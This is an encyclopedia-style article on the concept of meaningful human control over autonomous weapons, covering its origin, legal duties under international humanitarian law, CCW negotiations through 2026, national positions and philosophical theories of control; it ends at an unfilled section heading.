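# Meaningful human control over the use of lethal force

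## What the phrase means and where it came from

Meaningful human control is the idea that people, not machines, must decide in substance when and whom a weapon strikes. Their involvement must be real and sufficient, beyond mere presence somewhere in the process, but what counts as sufficient is disputed. A British campaign group brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Governments have argued over it since, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

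The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a radar and then attacks it. In a hypothetical strike, a crew launches one from a truck behind the front to search a district where their commander expects enemy air defences. An hour later the drone picks up a signal, dives on the source and destroys it, along with anything next to it. The commander ordered the search without knowing which radar the drone would find, or whether it would find any. The crew set the search area and launched the drone. Engineers had decided, perhaps years earlier, which signals would count as targets. All of these people made decisions that led to the strike, but none of them looked at that radar and chose to attack it at that moment.

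An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person intervening in those steps. Christof Heyns (2013), the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, used nearly the same definition in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, and noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had endorsed it. An *engagement* is a single use of force by a weapon against a target. A *target profile* is the set of sensed features, such as shape, heat or radar emission, that triggers the weapon. A Harpy's crew therefore selects a profile and a place rather than a target, and an engagement follows if something there matches the profile.

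By this definition, autonomous weapons were in service before the debate began. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, named the Harpy as one of two mobile weapons that operate without human approval of the specific target. Heyns also listed the Harpy among current systems, but wrote that no robot with full lethal autonomy was in use. He distinguished automatic machines, which work in structured, predictable settings, from autonomous ones, which work in open, changing settings, and this may explain part of the discrepancy. The Harpy is hard to classify this way because it has a simple trigger but flies over a complex area.

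### Degrees of control

Soldiers and engineers often describe a person's role by its place in a loop, the cycle in which a machine senses, processes and acts. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot fire without that person's command, as with remotely piloted drones. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while someone monitors it and can override it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody intervenes after activation, as with the Harpy. Heyns argued that people always remain in a "wider loop", since they set the goals and decide whether to activate the weapon. He also argued that the power to override may be ineffective, because the machine works in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind its choice. He counted a supervised weapon like this as autonomous in fact.

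A finer scale comes from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted it from research on how people supervise machinery, and attached a verdict to each level:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack. This could be acceptable, if the person has the time and attention to deliberate.
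3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. Unacceptable.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto the attack. Unacceptable.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack with no human involvement. Unacceptable.

The phrase "in the loop" covers someone who deliberates, someone who picks from a list and someone who only presses "approve", but the scale separates them. Sharkey rejected bare approval because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of doing one's own checking. The objection to the veto is partly legal, because the law presumes that civilians are protected, and a system that attacks unless somebody objects reverses that presumption.

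Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) rephrased the fourth level so that the supervisor "retains the power to override" the program and abort, with no mention of a time limit. This is close to the ordinary sense of "on the loop". Sharkey's version includes a time limit, so we can't tell from it whether supervision is bad in itself or only when rushed.

Sharkey's first level, the ideal, is also demanding because it requires full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers report. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, nevertheless argued that this pilot has meaningful human control, and that any usable version of the concept must fit the way people already use weapons.

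### Three legal duties

The case for keeping a person involved rests largely on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only the military, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible care before and during an attack, which includes checking the target, choosing the moment and weapon with civilians in mind, and calling off the attack if circumstances change.

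Telling a fighter from a civilian often requires interpreting their behavior. Heyns thought that robots would have difficulty establishing whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or telling a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. People make these mistakes too. Heyns conceded that a soldier facing an unknown figure may shoot immediately out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only after being fired on. A machine might well be better than a person at identifying objects with a distinctive signature, such as military radars.

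Proportionality is harder to delegate to a machine. No common unit measures civilian lives against military advantage, and a target's value changes with the course of the fighting. Lawyers apply the rule by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in good faith, a standard that relies on human judgment. The Harpy drone's target profile contains no information about who lives beside a radar, so only the commander can weigh those lives, and must do so in advance for every radar the drone might find.

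Time limits precautions, because an attacker can call off an attack only while still able to notice that something has changed. Two of Sharkey's five conditions for meaningful control address this problem. The person must be able to perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned, and must have a means of suspending or aborting it quickly.

None of this shows that an unsupervised weapon would necessarily break the law. Heyns expected some uses to comply with it, such as a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield, and others to break it.

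The opposing camps agree that machines decide nothing. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Nash (2014) told delegates on behalf of the campaign group Article 36 that the law binds human commanders, who must judge the legality of individual attacks case by case. The US delegation said at the same meeting that weapons do not make decisions, since people set the criteria and the machine matches its inputs against them. Wareham (2014), coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, records both statements in *Report on Activities*, an account of the meeting. Nash concludes that someone has to judge each attack, while the American description suggests that whoever set the criteria has already done the judging. On the American view, the Harpy's commander exercised judgement at launch, whereas on Nash's view the commander never reached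 the point where the law called for it.

### From British policy to the UN

The phrase came out of an argument about British doctrine. In 2011 a UK Ministry of Defence note on unmanned aircraft described a drone that finds a target and reports to a supervisor. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided that the system appropriately assessed the legal principles. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, Article 36 compared the two statements and asked what the minister's promise ruled out.

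The phrase "human control" means very little on its own. The group Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a weapon that does everything else by itself could still count as under human control. It therefore added the word "meaningful" and named three requirements, without claiming that the list was complete. Operators and planners need information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects in that area. A human operator should start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the outcome. These requirements applied to "individual attacks". One attack might include several objects, but control would cease to be meaningful once a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed timely thought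 about target, context and effects.

Launching the Harpy is a positive action that the commander can answer for, but the commander lacks information about the particular radar it will attack. If the whole search counts as one attack, good knowledge of the district might be enough. Whether the Harpy meets the standard may therefore depend on where one attack ends and the next begins, and Article 36 offered no rule for that.

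Discussion of human control began earlier. In 2010, a group of experts convened by Sharkey's committee warned of its loss, and a US directive of November 2012 required that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But UNIDIR, like Horowitz and Scharre, credits Article 36 with the full phrase.

Heyns's report, dated the same April, brought the weapons before governments. Heyns wrote that even if the machines followed the law and saved lives on average, it might still be wrong to let them determine who dies, because a human being should make that decision and bear its moral burden. Heyns called for national moratoria on the weapons. Twenty states responded when Heyns presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and several of them, including France, the UK and the US, wanted the CCW to take up the subject. In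 November the CCW's members agreed to do so, though any one of them could have blocked the decision.

Heyns had worried about police and other domestic uses as well as war, but the CCW deals primarily with weapons in armed conflict. Once the discussion moved there, human rights law soon received little attention.

### Agreement without a definition

About 87 countries came to the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Wareham, a campaigner, called meaningful human control the "primary point of common ground" there and listed Austria, France, Germany, Mexico, Norway and the UK among the states that stressed it. The chair's draft report, which Article 36 quoted in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, was more cautious, noting that many speakers said the notion "could be useful" and others said it required further study. The US kept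 to its own wording, "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Only five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) called for a ban.

Within thirteen months, a phrase coined by a campaign group had become the common vocabulary of a diplomatic meeting, though nobody had defined it. One reason it spread is that delegates could use it to discuss what people should do without first settling the harder question of what autonomy is. France thought it premature to define the weapons, and the US saw "no clean dividing lines" between degrees of autonomy. Delegates also needed no technical knowledge, as UNIDIR observed, and small states without advanced arsenals could contribute as much as large ones.

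The phrase's vagueness helped it gain support. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), calls this "constructive ambiguity". Horowitz and Scharre found that some people took meaningful human control to be a design principle that helps armies obey existing law, while others took it to be a new rule, on a par with distinction and proportionality, that could outlaw a weapon even if it met all the existing rules. A delegate could endorse the phrase on either understanding. It is also awkward to argue against, since that seems to mean defending meaningless control.

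UNIDIR saw no great harm in leaving the phrase undefined, since IHL treaties also leave other terms undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering". But Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear meaning, the phrase risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appeared to resolve the problem without resolving it.

Both had some evidence for their view, because the wording was already becoming looser. UNIDIR noticed that people were dropping "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over the attack, the weapon or some of its functions. Article 36 had been flexible about the adjective, and its briefing paper for the May meeting, Article 36 (2014), invited states to reaffirm "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" control. By November, as Article 36 noted in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW* (2014), states were speaking of meaningful,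 adequate or sufficient control, or of judgement.

AI and robotics researchers took up the phrase in July 2015, when they announced an open letter at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 signatures from researchers in these fields and over 11,000 from others. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned mainly of an arms race. It argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials and would become cheap, ubiquitous and available to terrorists and dictators. It gave armed quadcopters that search for people who meet pre-defined criteria as an example of such weapons, and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. It ended by asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" but did not explain "meaningful human control".

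In 2013 the phrase had been a requirement for attacks, but there it identified which weapons to prohibit. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), likewise described fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. This is convenient for a campaign, but the scope of such a ban depends on an undefined phrase.

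### The Guiding Principles of 2019

In 2017 the CCW moved the subject from informal meetings to a Group of Governmental Experts, a body of state delegations. The Group agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW's members adopted the set that November. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce the text in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Several principles restate points no state had disputed: IHL applies to these weapons, people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states must review the legality of new weapons. Others concern hacking, terrorists acquiring the weapons, and the protection of peaceful technology.

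None of the principles uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The nearest wording is a "responsible chain of human command and control", which describes military organisation in general. The added principle, lettered (c), refers to "human–machine interaction", which may take different forms and occur at different points in a weapon's life. Its quality and extent should depend on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, among other factors. Programming or testing the Harpy counts as this kind of interaction. The principle does not clearly require a person to do anything at the moment of attack.

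Most states kept using "human control" in the 2019 meetings, but Australia and the US objected that "control" could have different and even contradictory meanings. At American insistence, the Group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its report, over protests from Brazil, Costa Rica and others. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes welcomed the link in principle (c) between human involvement and legal compliance, but thought it useful "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". The Group attempted that work in its drafts of 2024 to 2026, where the wording became "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

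## How states word the requirement

Governments use at least seven phrases for the role people must play in an attack, and a single test case makes them easier to compare. In this case, an army believes enemy armour is hiding in a town where some civilians remain. A crew launches a loitering munition with a target profile for armoured vehicles, a search area covering the town, and an hour of fuel. The munition will attack any vehicle that matches the profile, without anyone approving the individual strike. The crew can recall it while the radio link holds.

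No government has ruled on exactly this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from the wording and the reasons diplomats have given for it.

| Phrase | Who uses it | The munition over the town |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Article 36, the EU, many other states | Forbidden on Article 36's 2013 reading if each vehicle is a separate attack, because nobody assesses it. Other users of the phrase might allow it. |
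| Human control at all times, to a degree that depends on context | Germany | Doubtful unless the crew supervises the whole search |
| Sufficient human control | France | Allowed if the chain of command set adequate limits beforehand |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | United Kingdom | Allowed if British commanders think the involvement suits a town |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | UN draft of December 2025 | Allowed within limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes |
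| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Allowed, though a town calls for more judgment than open sea |
| Good faith human judgement and care | United States, in March 2026 | Allowed if the commander honestly and carefully judged the search lawful |

### Europe

The EU's common position is that people must be able to decide on lethal force, control the weapons they use and answer for the result. The European Defence Fund makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its grants. But defence remains a national matter, and member states interpret the principle differently, according to *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

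France and Germany have promoted a "two-tier" approach since 2021. It would ban weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL and regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions. Germany holds that IHL itself requires a human being to decide over life and death, and it counts control in design as well as in use. France would ban only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It calls the rest "partially autonomous" and accepts that programming, mission planning and limits on the operation can give people sufficient control over them. The French ban would be narrow, since few armies would want a weapon outside their own chain of command. It also suits France, which prizes its freedom of action and is developing a fighter aircraft meant to fly with autonomous escorts.

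Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. The pledge therefore rules out the munition over the town only if Britain decides that a launch and a recall button are too little involvement. Britain adds that the involvement must result in meaningful human control. Its main argument for flexible wording is that environments and missions differ too much to set a threshold in advance. When 39 states, including France and Germany, declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, Britain was not among them.

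### The United States, Russia and China

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The appropriate level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and can differ between functions of the same weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives an example close to the test case: a defence against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a complex urban setting. An American commander would have reason to watch the town more closely than a stretch of sea, but the phrase does not forbid the search.

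The US delegation gives three reasons for its wording: IHL already demands human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precautions; a fixed standard would handicap states that obey it against enemies who do not; and responsibility stays in any case with the people who set the mission, monitor the weapon and review its legality. The post adds that a rigid rule could keep operators in constant manual mode. That worry applies to few of the actual proposals. Norway, a firm defender of the words "human control", told the Group in September 2026 that they do not imply constant direct control, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. The post also concedes that without safeguards such as minimum review procedures, the American standard risks becoming a formality.

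In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), writing for a women's peace organisation in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that many delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians. A few weeks earlier the Pentagon had pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk".

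Pakistan argued in September that a standard of care covers only how a person behaves, while control also requires the capacity to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". A commander might study fresh images of the town, honestly conclude that the streets are empty of civilians, and launch. If the link then fails after ten minutes, nobody can stop the munition for the remaining fifty, even though the commander acted with good faith and care.

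Russia accepts the term "human control" and calls it important for compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Its delegate said so at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under Russia's version, the town search is forbidden only if Russian rules forbid it. Russia also sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

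In brief remarks at the same meeting, China supported further rules within the CCW but gave no formula for control. Its 2022 working paper was more specific and separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The characteristics of an unacceptable weapon included people's inability to intervene during the attack or terminate it. A highly autonomous weapon was acceptable if it always remained under human control and people could suspend it at any time. The munition seems to meet those conditions only while the crew has a link to it.

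### The draft of December 2025

The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to bring these positions together in a *rolling text*, a series of drafts of elements for a possible international instrument. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the Group and for lethal autonomous weapons systems), contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It described such judgement and control as necessary for compliance with international law, and listed five measures by which states "should" ensure them:

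1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon. A person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
2. The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it may carry out on its own.
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
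4. People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
5. The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The munition over the town could meet all five requirements without anyone approving a strike. The commander would limit the search to, say, one hour, six streets and two vehicles, and the munition would self-destruct if it lost its link. The draft requires control over the conditions of the search, whereas Article 36 originally asked for a judgement on each attack. The draft sets no maximum area or duration, so how much the limits protect civilians depends on the figures the user chooses.

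Other parts of the draft covered measures before and around an attack: legal reviews, realistic tests, training, understandable interfaces, and safeguards against biased data and automation bias. Most of these provisions also used "should".

### What survived in September 2026

When the Group met in March 2026, over 40 states wanted to negotiate from this draft, and by the end of the week over 70 did, by Varella's count. But because the Group decides by consensus, the minority could still insist on changes.

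Before the last session, the Chair's draft of July 2026 dropped the restriction of the weapons to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had read that restriction as allowing attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why this limit matters with the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that time, but a tank stays military from one hour to the next, while the bus could be back in civilian service when the weapon strikes. A munition searching for buses in a town could easily hit one by mistake in this way.

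During the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because people were likely to read the older phrase as meaning continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain supported it because armed forces rely on many kinds of control, and direct human control is only one of them. Pakistan replied that only people limit the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "control" without "human" suggests a machine could control itself. Norway called the older phrase "already a major concession" but was willing to consider the reversal. The new order prevailed, and in that week's drafts a separate paragraph on the factors that affect how people exercise judgement and control also replaced "context-appropriate".

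States found it harder to agree on when people must make the judgement. The Chair's wording allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Norway objected that this made a judgement before activation always sufficient. If refugees enter the town twenty minutes into the search, the duty of constant care requires the attacker to reconsider. Norway and Pakistan therefore backed an Irish proposal that people must retain the capacity to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore thought this impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds, and Israel objected to requiring a human determination for each use. Norway answered that the clause would only require that, if the law calls for a judgement at some point, a person be able to apply it to the weapon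 then. When In den Bosch presented the result a week later, he said that the text specifies how people exercise control and judgement, but he did not say whose clause had been adopted.

The Group adopted the report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The report is dated 4 September, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The adopted elements still include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the scale of an operation, and measures against biased data and automation bias. The summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), lists limits on target types, duration and area, but doesn't mention a limit on the number of engagements or the restriction to military objects. Nigeria, Norway, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC had all asked for the limit on engagements to be restored. Norway saw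 it as a practical way to require new human authorisation after a certain number of strikes. The summary also says that people should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. The December draft did not include "where feasible", which might now excuse the crew in the town if they lost their link to the weapon.

Human Rights Watch lists further losses and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on them:

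- The reference to ethical considerations disappeared. Israel had asked in open session to cut the sentence containing it.
- References to the design and development of the weapons disappeared.
- The July draft's paragraph 39 had required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations complained that IHL contains no such agreed terms. The Chair first added explanations, and in the end the terms went. The adopted text requires only that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".
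- The legal benchmark narrowed from international law in general. Human Rights Watch describes the new one as IHL alone. The Chair's version is "international law applicable in armed conflict", close to an American proposal, and Norway thought similar words would still cover human rights law wherever it applies in war.

The Chair removed the paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

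### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The main definition in the December draft did not mention death. Before adoption, the Chair recorded that capability governs the whole paragraph, so a system's intended purpose or main function does not matter. The legal scholar Aurel Sari warned in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could cover sensors and software merely because they might feed data to an autonomous weapon.

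The characterisation also excludes a system when the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target, or "specific group of targets", and the timing. Delegations asked what counted as a group, because a broad answer would have left few or no systems within the definition. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the Chair explained that a group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system picks its own targets does not count.

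The Group's measures on control apply if the crew tells the munition to find armoured vehicles anywhere in the town, but not if the crew has spotted a column of six tanks on the northern road and sends the munition against that column at a chosen time.

Turkey then stated for the record that it accepted the report on condition that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It read paragraph 36(d), which bars weapons from changing their own mission parameters, as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had authorised. It also read each "must" in the text as binding a state only to the extent of its existing obligations. This matters because Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies much of the law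 on attacks.

A statement by one state does not settle what the text means for the others. The ICRC agrees with Turkey that the requirement is not new, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because in its view existing IHL already obliges people to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in each attack. It therefore treats the measures as a minimum, with details that vary from weapon to weapon. Israel, the US and South Korea regarded them as tools that may help in some circumstances. If a commander launches the munition without any time limit, the commander has neglected a necessary measure on the ICRC's view, but may still have acted lawfully on Israel's.

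### The decision of November 2026

The question of binding rules went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. In late October a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to negotiate an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the Group to draft a binding protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that armies could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and that governments could revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

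The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that endorsed the September elements and gave the Group two more years, with ten days of meetings in each, to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". Reuters (2026) reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome and that around 100 countries had backed binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC, which still wants bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those aimed at people, spoke of a missed opportunity.

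The Group is to recommend in its 2028 report what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Group must adopt that report by consensus. Any protocol would bind only the states that join it.

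## Philosophical accounts of what makes control meaningful

The diplomats argued over wording partly because they had no shared idea of what control is. Campaigners and defence analysts tried to supply one by listing the conditions under which a person controls an attack. Philosophers first asked what makes a person responsible for anything, and then what happens when a machine carries out part of the act.

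### The practitioners' lists

Article 36 (2016), in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, a background paper by Richard Moyes for that year's CCW meeting, began from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Some control is therefore necessary, and it must pass a threshold. Moyes used "meaningful" as a marker for that threshold, and proposed four elements that determine whether an attack passes it:

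- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand how it works.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- A person makes a timely judgement and acts on it, with some capacity to intervene if the weapon operates for long.
- A framework of accountability covers the commander and also the people who produce the weapon and supply the information.

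Article 36's three requirements of 2013 had barely covered the machine itself or time. Moyes treated predictability as depending on both the weapon and where it is used, so the same munition is easier to control over open sea than over a town. But each element needs its own test of how much is enough, and Moyes supplied none. For example, a commander might reasonably authorise strikes on a group of fighting vehicles in a small, familiar area. If the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about the surroundings of each one, and existing law does not specify how much knowledge is enough.

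Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control from how soldiers use weapons now. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, engineers design and test the weapon, and armies train the operators, so that control is effective. By this standard, Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, who relies on sensors but judges whether to shoot, has meaningful control, while a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on does not, even if each press fires a weapon.

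They objected to the stricter list from Sharkey's committee, which required full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and a stone can't be recalled once it leaves a sling. This is a good objection to an account of what control has always required, but a weaker one to a proposal that autonomous weapons should meet a higher standard than slings, because autonomous weapons search for their targets. It is also hard to condemn anything armies have long accepted using a standard based on existing practice.

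### Control as a condition of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that proposals for meaningful human control lacked a theory to justify them. The philosopher Peter Asaro held that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Mark Roorda held that NATO's targeting procedures could preserve control even if nobody takes part in the strike itself. It is difficult to say which of them is right without an account of what control is.

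They found their account in the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions:

- The process that leads to the action responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise the reason and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street, and cannot go out to help, fails this condition.
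- The process is the person's own. They see that their choices affect the world, and that others may praise or blame them for it, and they have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who acts after brainwashing fails this condition.

A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose to rely on the coin. The theory is useful for weapons because it allows someone to be responsible for the output of a process they do not steer. It is also *compatibilist*, meaning that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. Delegating part of a decision to a machine therefore doesn't automatically remove responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the operators, the interface and the weapon as one extended decision process, and adapted both of the theory's conditions to it.

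### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition adapts the idea of responsiveness to reasons. It requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software separate people from the effects.

The *tracing* condition adapts ownership. There must be "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who meets both of these requirements:

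1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

Tracking borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Let *P* be the statement that children are present at the target. A system tracks *P* if two conditionals hold:

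- If *P* were false, the system would not register that children are present.
- If *P* were true, the system would register that children are present.

Meaningful control depends partly on how a weapon would behave in situations that may never have arisen, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without mistakes by looking for snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow. A photograph of a husky in snow would have revealed the flaw. A weapon must track both the morally relevant facts and the reasons of the people behind it. When a change in the facts changes what those people have reason to do, the weapon's behaviour must change too. Probabilistic systems can qualify, though somebody has to decide how reliable they must be.

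The tracing condition extends an idea that philosophers use for drunk drivers. A driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. With weapons, someone else, such as a designer or commander, may have made the earlier choice. The condition is also meant to prevent harm by ensuring that someone able and motivated to avert it is there beforehand.

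### A mine, a prompt and a sentry gun

Three simple cases show what the conditions do. The verdicts are inferences from the two definitions.

A pressure mine explodes when something heavy enough steps on it. The officer who had it laid wants to stop enemy soldiers and has strong reasons not to kill a farmer, but the mine would explode under either of them, so it fails tracking. It easily satisfies tracing, because it is simple and the officer can know what it will do and who will be blamed. The mine is therefore not under meaningful human control, even though someone is responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings, as separate lanes might for automated cars. A fence around the mine would improve tracking in this way by keeping farmers out. The fence would stop helping if it fell down, or when the war ended and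 the officer no longer had a reason to kill anyone there.

In the second case, a drone operator sees a prompt that a target is confirmed and approves it without knowing what the software examined. If the operator would have approved any prompt, the presence of children at the target would change the outcome only if it changed the prompt, so the operator's approval adds nothing to tracking. The operator may expect blame but does not understand the system, and so cannot be the person whom tracing requires. An engineer or a commander might be that person, so the weapon could still be under meaningful human control even though the operator contributes nothing to it.

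The third case is a sentry gun that fires at any person who enters a strip of land. A soldier walks in with raised hands and the gun kills him. His surrender gave the gun's owners a decisive reason not to shoot, but the gun would have fired either way, so tracking fails. Whether tracing fails depends on what people knew. If the commander knew that the gun could not recognise surrender, the death traces back to the commander. But the engineers may have known the gun's limits and assumed that the army would take responsibility for using it properly, while the commander accepted responsibility but overestimated the gun. Tracing then fails because no one both understood the gun's limits and accepted responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, even though no one intended any misuse.

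A guard who watches the strip and can stop the gun from firing would fix the tracking failure, because the conditions apply to the gun and the guard together. So a supervisor contributes to meaningful control to the extent that they would actually change what the gun does.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not fully side with either Asaro or Roorda. They agreed with Roorda that control does not need a person close to the strike in time or space, but argued that procedures assign a task without ensuring that anyone can perform it. A general would have to assess the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the need for supervision, the staff's capacity to switch it off, its resistance to tampering and the operators' training. They doubted that commanders in 2018 could do all this. They also concluded that a robot that starts attacks unsupervised in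 an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, but left open that future weapons might be.

### Four design properties

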